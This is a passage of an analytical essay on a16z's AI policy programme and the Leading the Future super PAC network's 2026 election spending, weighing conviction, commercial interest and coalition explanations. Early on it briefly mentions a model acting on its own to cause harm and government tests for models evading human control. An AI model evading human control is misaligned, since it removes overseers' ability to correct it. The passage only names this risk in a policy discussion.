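After the veto, a16z turned its objections into a policy programme. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, stated the main principle in the title of a January 2025 article (Perault, 2025, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*). He writes that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how people make hammers. He argues that governments should focus on enforcement because fraud and discrimination are already illegal, whether or not the offender uses AI. A later a16z guide calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way to address harms that prosecutors can pursue directly.

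This works well for fraud, where courts can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but badly for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A prosecution after a biological attack would come too late, the damage could exceed everything the culprit owns, and if a model acted on its own, there might be no criminal to charge. Perault's history is also selective. Governments have mostly left software developers alone, but they inspect the design of aircraft, reactors and medicines before anyone can use them.

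The second part of the programme is a single national standard. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress take the lead on regulating model development while states police harmful uses. States would keep their powers over consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to publish "AI model facts", including the model's developer, release date, intended uses and supported languages.

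None of the facts on a16z's list concerns danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, so a federal law that replaced it with that list would require much less of them. The roadmap does suggest that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including evading human control, but it proposes no duties for a developer whose model does badly in the tests. The suggestion is still a notable concession from a firm whose co-founder had called such fears a "superstitious handwave".

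a16z has been more successful on thresholds. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Perault and his colleague Guido Appenzeller explain that a startup building on someone else's open model may have no way to know what the original training cost. They would rather count revenue, because a company with large sales can usually afford lawyers. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both do this, at $500 million a year, although SB 53 still makes smaller developers that pass the computation threshold publish limited information, according to the California State Assembly. Appenzeller still objects that one company reached sales of $500 million a year after about 15 months, with only tens of employees. Perault admits that a lawmaker could reasonably answer that such a company can afford a lawyer.

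### The method borrowed from Fairshake

a16z's political money went to cryptocurrency before it went to AI. By July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, according to Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent roughly $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections.

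Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, who had questioned the energy use of crypto mining. Fairshake spent $10 million against her in the March primary. Its advertisements attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. Porter finished third. She had been behind in the polls, so the money may not have changed the result, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry might hurt their own campaigns. Adam Schiff won the seat and has since proposed some of the strictest rules for the AI industry in his MONITOR Act, which would require government approval for advanced AI models.

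Fairshake also angered its allies when it bought $12 million of advertising in August 2024 for the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The Democratic investor Ron Conway was about to discuss crypto legislation with the party's Senate leader at the time. He broke with the group in a furious email to a16z's founders and others, as Moore (2025) recounts in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Brown lost his seat, but a year later Conway was supporting Leading the Future.

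The new network copied Fairshake's two-party structure, and its plan to score legislators followed the example of another crypto group, Stand With Crypto. The approach suits Horowitz's single-issue test, because a donor who cares about only one subject can support a Democrat in one district and a Republican in another. Any industry with enough money could use the same approach, with or without techno-optimism.

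The defeat of a federal moratorium on state AI laws gave the AI industry a reason to spend on elections. The House of Representatives passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Supporters in the Senate tied it to federal broadband money and then discussed a five-year version, but Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Leading the Future launched eight weeks later.

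The industry may have turned to changing who sat in Congress because lobbying had failed. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, since a16z had announced its electoral strategy in 2023 and Fairshake had already shown how to carry it out. The near-unanimous vote also overstates the opposition to preemption, because many senators who liked it abandoned the measure once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the result showed that the industry lacked dependable allies in both parties.

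### Whom the rules would burden

The regulatory capture argument fits the RAISE Act poorly. The Act's revenue threshold exempts nearly all startups, so the cost of compliance falls on incumbents and, if anything, startups gain a slight advantage. The network's founding donors also include the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world, although Andreessen's argument implies that people in that position would ask for regulation.

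Anthropic fits the bootlegger story better, since it is also large and its money supports candidates who favour stricter rules. But bootleggers would normally prefer rules that hurt someone else, and the laws Anthropic has backed, including SB 53, put their main burdens on companies like Anthropic itself.

a16z has several answers. One is that startups depend on open models from large developers, so a rule that discourages those developers also harms startups. That was a serious objection to SB 1047 and to the first version of the RAISE Act, but it has much less force against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which do not ban any releases.

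Large companies could also pass their compliance costs on to startups through higher prices, but the increases would probably be small. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spent $5 million a year on compliance, a generous estimate for publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, it could recover the full cost by raising prices 1%. A larger developer with similar costs would need a smaller increase.

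The complaint about conflicting state laws is stronger in general, because a small company cannot keep up with fifty legislatures. But the roadmap would still let states regulate how people use AI, so most startups would still face much of the patchwork, for instance when they sell software for hiring or tutoring. The state rules it would remove concern model development, where the main burdens now fall on the largest companies. Removing them would benefit a startup that hoped to train frontier models, and a16z if it had invested in one.

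Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, calls the agenda a "VC wish list" and argues that a16z simply wants whatever raises the value of its investments. In its August 2024 letter, the firm reported holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, which gives him some support. In the agenda, it also attacks a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would have affected venture capitalists directly, and complains that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Such a purchase makes money for the startup's investors but also removes a competitor. Supporting such purchases is hard to reconcile with campaigning against the power of large companies, although the hope of selling a startup does encourage people to found one.

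Karpf goes too far when he says that the agenda has nothing to do with innovation. Its demands for more skilled immigration and nuclear power could help many people with no stake in a16z. A venture capitalist who sincerely believed that startups drive progress would also invest in them and lobby for them, so either conviction or self-interest would explain the overlap between the agenda and a16z's portfolio. The two motives would lead to different positions only where helping startups would cost a16z money. Acquisitions are the clearest such case in the agenda, and there a16z's founders took the investors' side.

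## Whether the ideas explain the network's conduct

Andreessen and Horowitz published their views on technology before they funded the network, but that does not show the views caused the spending. Commercial interest and coalition politics could also explain what the network did in 2026.

The argument that the network acts from conviction rests on Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI causes deaths. Someone who believes this has a moral reason to fight even a mild safety law, because it creates an office whose staff can later ask for stricter rules. That person should oppose safety rules even where they cost the donors little.

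Commercial motives could explain the donations even if friendlier laws raised the value of the donors' companies only slightly. Suppose a venture capital firm holds $10 billion in AI companies and its partners keep 20% of the profits. If friendlier laws raised the value of those holdings by 2.5%, the partners would earn $50 million, as much as a16z gave the network. Donors who reason this way should oppose rules in proportion to what the rules would cost their companies, and accept those that would cost little.

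Coalition politics could also explain the network's platform, because its donors differ on AI regulation. a16z has fought rules on how companies develop AI, whereas the chief executive of OpenAI, Brockman's company, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. A group like this can campaign only for what all its members accept, so its platform should be limited to a few broad demands. This would not explain why anyone gave money, so it could be true alongside either of the other explanations.

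| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Opposition to safety rules even where they cost donors little | Support for rules that slow development |
| Commercial interest | Opposition in proportion to a rule's cost | Heavy spending against cheap rules |
| Coalition politics | A broad platform that every donor accepts | A platform that follows one donor's views |

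### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress in 2026. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, while the stronger version of the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature. Moffatt and Vlasto argued that the Act would add to a patchwork of state laws, slow American progress and help China.

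Hochul then had the Act weakened, and the network began to support it. The network kept opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Its campaign against him cost about $8.2 million. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had received only $5 million from the lead committee by the end of 2025, so at least $3 million of the spending almost certainly came after the compromise.

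Bores's supporters spent more. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts total spending by all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Estimates for Public First's network alone range from about $13 million to $15 million.

The network's ads avoided the policy dispute. According to the agency Winsome Marketing, the ads attacked Bores over contracts that his former employer, the data analysis company Palantir, had with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Joe Lonsdale, who supports the network, co-founded Palantir. Bores says he left the company because of its work for ICE. Public First's ads blamed "right-wing billionaires" for the attacks.

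Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on building data centres. He told supporters that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

The network's effect on the result is unclear. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the network's attacks raised his profile. But Public First's spending also raised his profile, and little-known candidates often gain support as an election approaches.

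The campaign against Bores fits financial interest as well as conviction, because an investor would value a warning to other politicians as much as a believer would. The network spent millions of dollars against him although it said it supported the amended Act he co-wrote, which is cheap to comply with. That seems to point to conviction, but the donors had more to fear from the laws he might write next and from politicians who might copy him. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Molly White made the same point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), adding that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

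The choice of target also looks practical. Bores was the only candidate the network spent money against in the primaries. It spent nothing in the primary against Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress in San Francisco with Public First's support. If the aim was to punish legislators who write safety laws, the network had at least as much reason to attack Wiener. But California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so the network would have struggled to eliminate him in June.

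### Rules and candidates the network accepts

In May 2026 Build American AI supported an Illinois bill on advanced AI but objected to its requirement for outside audits. According to Gizmodo, the nonprofit wrote that audits "will be important, if implemented properly and professionally", but warned that officials without enough expertise could make them political or ineffective. Illinois kept the requirement, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

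This is roughly what we would expect from commercial interest, since the network accepted the cheaper duties and resisted a more expensive one. Audits are also more likely than paperwork to delay a release, so a committed accelerationist might object to them too. The network's support for the rest of the bill is harder to reconcile with accelerationist beliefs, unless it was accepting a mild law to prevent a stronger one.

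Vlasto told CNBC that the network did not oppose state laws, citing its support for the RAISE Act. But its main demand remains a single national framework that overrides state rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. All the donors can support this demand because it doesn't specify what the framework would require. This vagueness suits a coalition, although a single donor might also choose it to attract votes in Congress.

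The network's candidates do not share the manifesto's hostility to regulation either. The network has endorsed the Democratic representatives Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who have all said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Their reasons include privacy, security, jobs and the environment. The network spent about $1.1 million on Torres, $638,000 on Menendez and $292,000 on Hoyle.

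These endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem that the network lacks conviction. Most politicians now favour some regulation of AI, so a network that insisted on pure accelerationists would have almost nobody to support. The spending on Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, is stronger evidence. Leading the Future spent $473,000 supporting him and Public First spent $808,000, although the two networks exist to oppose each other. At least one of them must have cared more about being on good terms with a member of Congress than about whether he was committed to its views.

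### Ads that leave out AI

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. Koltai drew on Google's public archive of political ads and traced the money behind the ads through FEC filings.

In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, Think Big's Republican counterpart, American Mission, called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. The Gober ad came closest when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", and American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

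The network's ads do not look like a campaign to convert voters to techno-optimism, but they reveal little about what the donors believe. Koltai found that Public First's affiliates, which want stronger safety rules, also praised or criticised Trump according to the audience, in ads that did not mention AI. The absence of AI from the network's ads therefore does not show that its donors lack convictions.

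Both networks had a practical reason to avoid talking about AI. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. A consultant who wanted a candidate to win would have avoided praising faster AI development, even if every donor believed in it.

### Where the money went

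Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly ones where the outcome was in doubt, and $21.3 million of that went to the Bores race. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, with 31% of it (about $2.3 million) going to competitive races, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The only competitive race the network spent on was that of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whom it supported.

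Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, attributed this caution to public anger over data centres and AI, which he told Sledge the companies had underestimated. A poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio is consistent with his explanation. About three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less willing to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. But a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll.

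Another reason, Sledge suggests in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), may be to buy "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. This would suit an investor, who mainly needs to prevent expensive rules. It fits the network's stated goal of a national framework less well, because passing one requires a majority in both houses. Still, politicians in safe seats tend to stay in office and gain influence, so a patient believer in the network's ideas might also support them.

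The filings do not identify everyone who worked on the campaigns. The network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this broke the rules on disclosing consultants and advertisers. The network has defended its tactics as legal. Bot Mutiny noted in October that the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to act on the complaint.

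### "JonathanDoomer" and other attacks on safety advocates

Build American AI runs issue campaigns, so it can talk about AI without worrying about a candidate's chances. In June 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, connected Build American AI to fake social media accounts. One, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions, attacks on innovation, and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Politico later called the account a straw man for the arguments the network thought its opponents were making. Build American AI responded that such accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

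The account resembles Andreessen's descriptions of "doomers" as an apocalypse cult, and it is some of the better evidence that the founders' view of their opponents influenced the network. But political campaigns often caricature the other side, and the reporting links the account to Build American AI, not to Andreessen or Horowitz personally.

A later investigation provides limited evidence about the network. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles about AI, some of them attacking "AI doomers". One post, labelled as an ad, named Build American AI. Many of the other campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", an odd message for a group connected to OpenAI's president, so the network may have had nothing to do with them.

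### What the other donors say

Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans gave about 99% of the network's $75.9 million in disclosed gifts, so Greg Brockman's reasons for giving matter more than those of any other donor outside a16z.

Brockman has said his political donations serve OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. He told Wired in February 2026 that AI would be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" (quoted in Gizmodo). In an earlier post on X, he wrote that the government must work with the industry so that AI is "developed responsibly at home" and the country stays competitive (quoted in Business Insider, 2026). He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

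These statements express a milder conviction than the manifesto's. Brockman presents responsible development as a goal, whereas Andreessen treats almost any delay as a moral wrong. Brockman's conviction is also hard to separate from his business, since he believes OpenAI's success will benefit humanity.

Brockman's later retreat from further donations had more to do with the company. In his June message to staff, which became public on 30 September, he wrote that he felt "terrible" that the network kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. Stan reports that he had already said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending. Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave that group more than $215,000,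 but news of their gifts came after Brockman's message, so earlier criticism from staff is a more likely cause.

OpenAI's connection to the network is disputed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company does not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that the statement omits that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped establish the network. Lehane, who had earlier helped launch Fairshake, held talks with a16z's Collin McCune before the network began. The involvement of two senior corporate lobbyists supports the commercial explanation, though donors with strong convictions would also want experienced people to promote their ideas.

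The motives of the smaller donors are less clear. CNBC names Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and Perplexity as donors without giving their reasons. Perplexity and Conway together supplied less than 1% of the disclosed total. All three donors' names may have helped the network more than their money did. Lonsdale is a prominent Republican donor and Conway a prominent Democratic one, which helps a network that wants influence in both parties.

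### The midterm results

By the end of June, the network had supported 28 candidates. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, according to CNBC. This record is weak evidence of the network's power, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

The network's largest spending on a November race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also reports that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

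Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The crypto and AI industries deny losing, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that easy victories inflate their record. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In close races, most of the two industries' money went to losing candidates.

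Public First's interpretation goes too far, because Republicans it had supported also lost. Democrats had a good year nationally, which probably explains many of these defeats better than AI does. The South Carolina race is stronger evidence of hostility to the industry, since Andrews attacked Graham over data centres, but she also benefited from the Democrats' good year.

Even before the vote, OpenAI's Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the donors come to agree, their next decisions could distinguish between the explanations better than the 2026 campaign did. An investor has little reason to keep funding a failed strategy, but someone who thinks delay causes deaths might try again.
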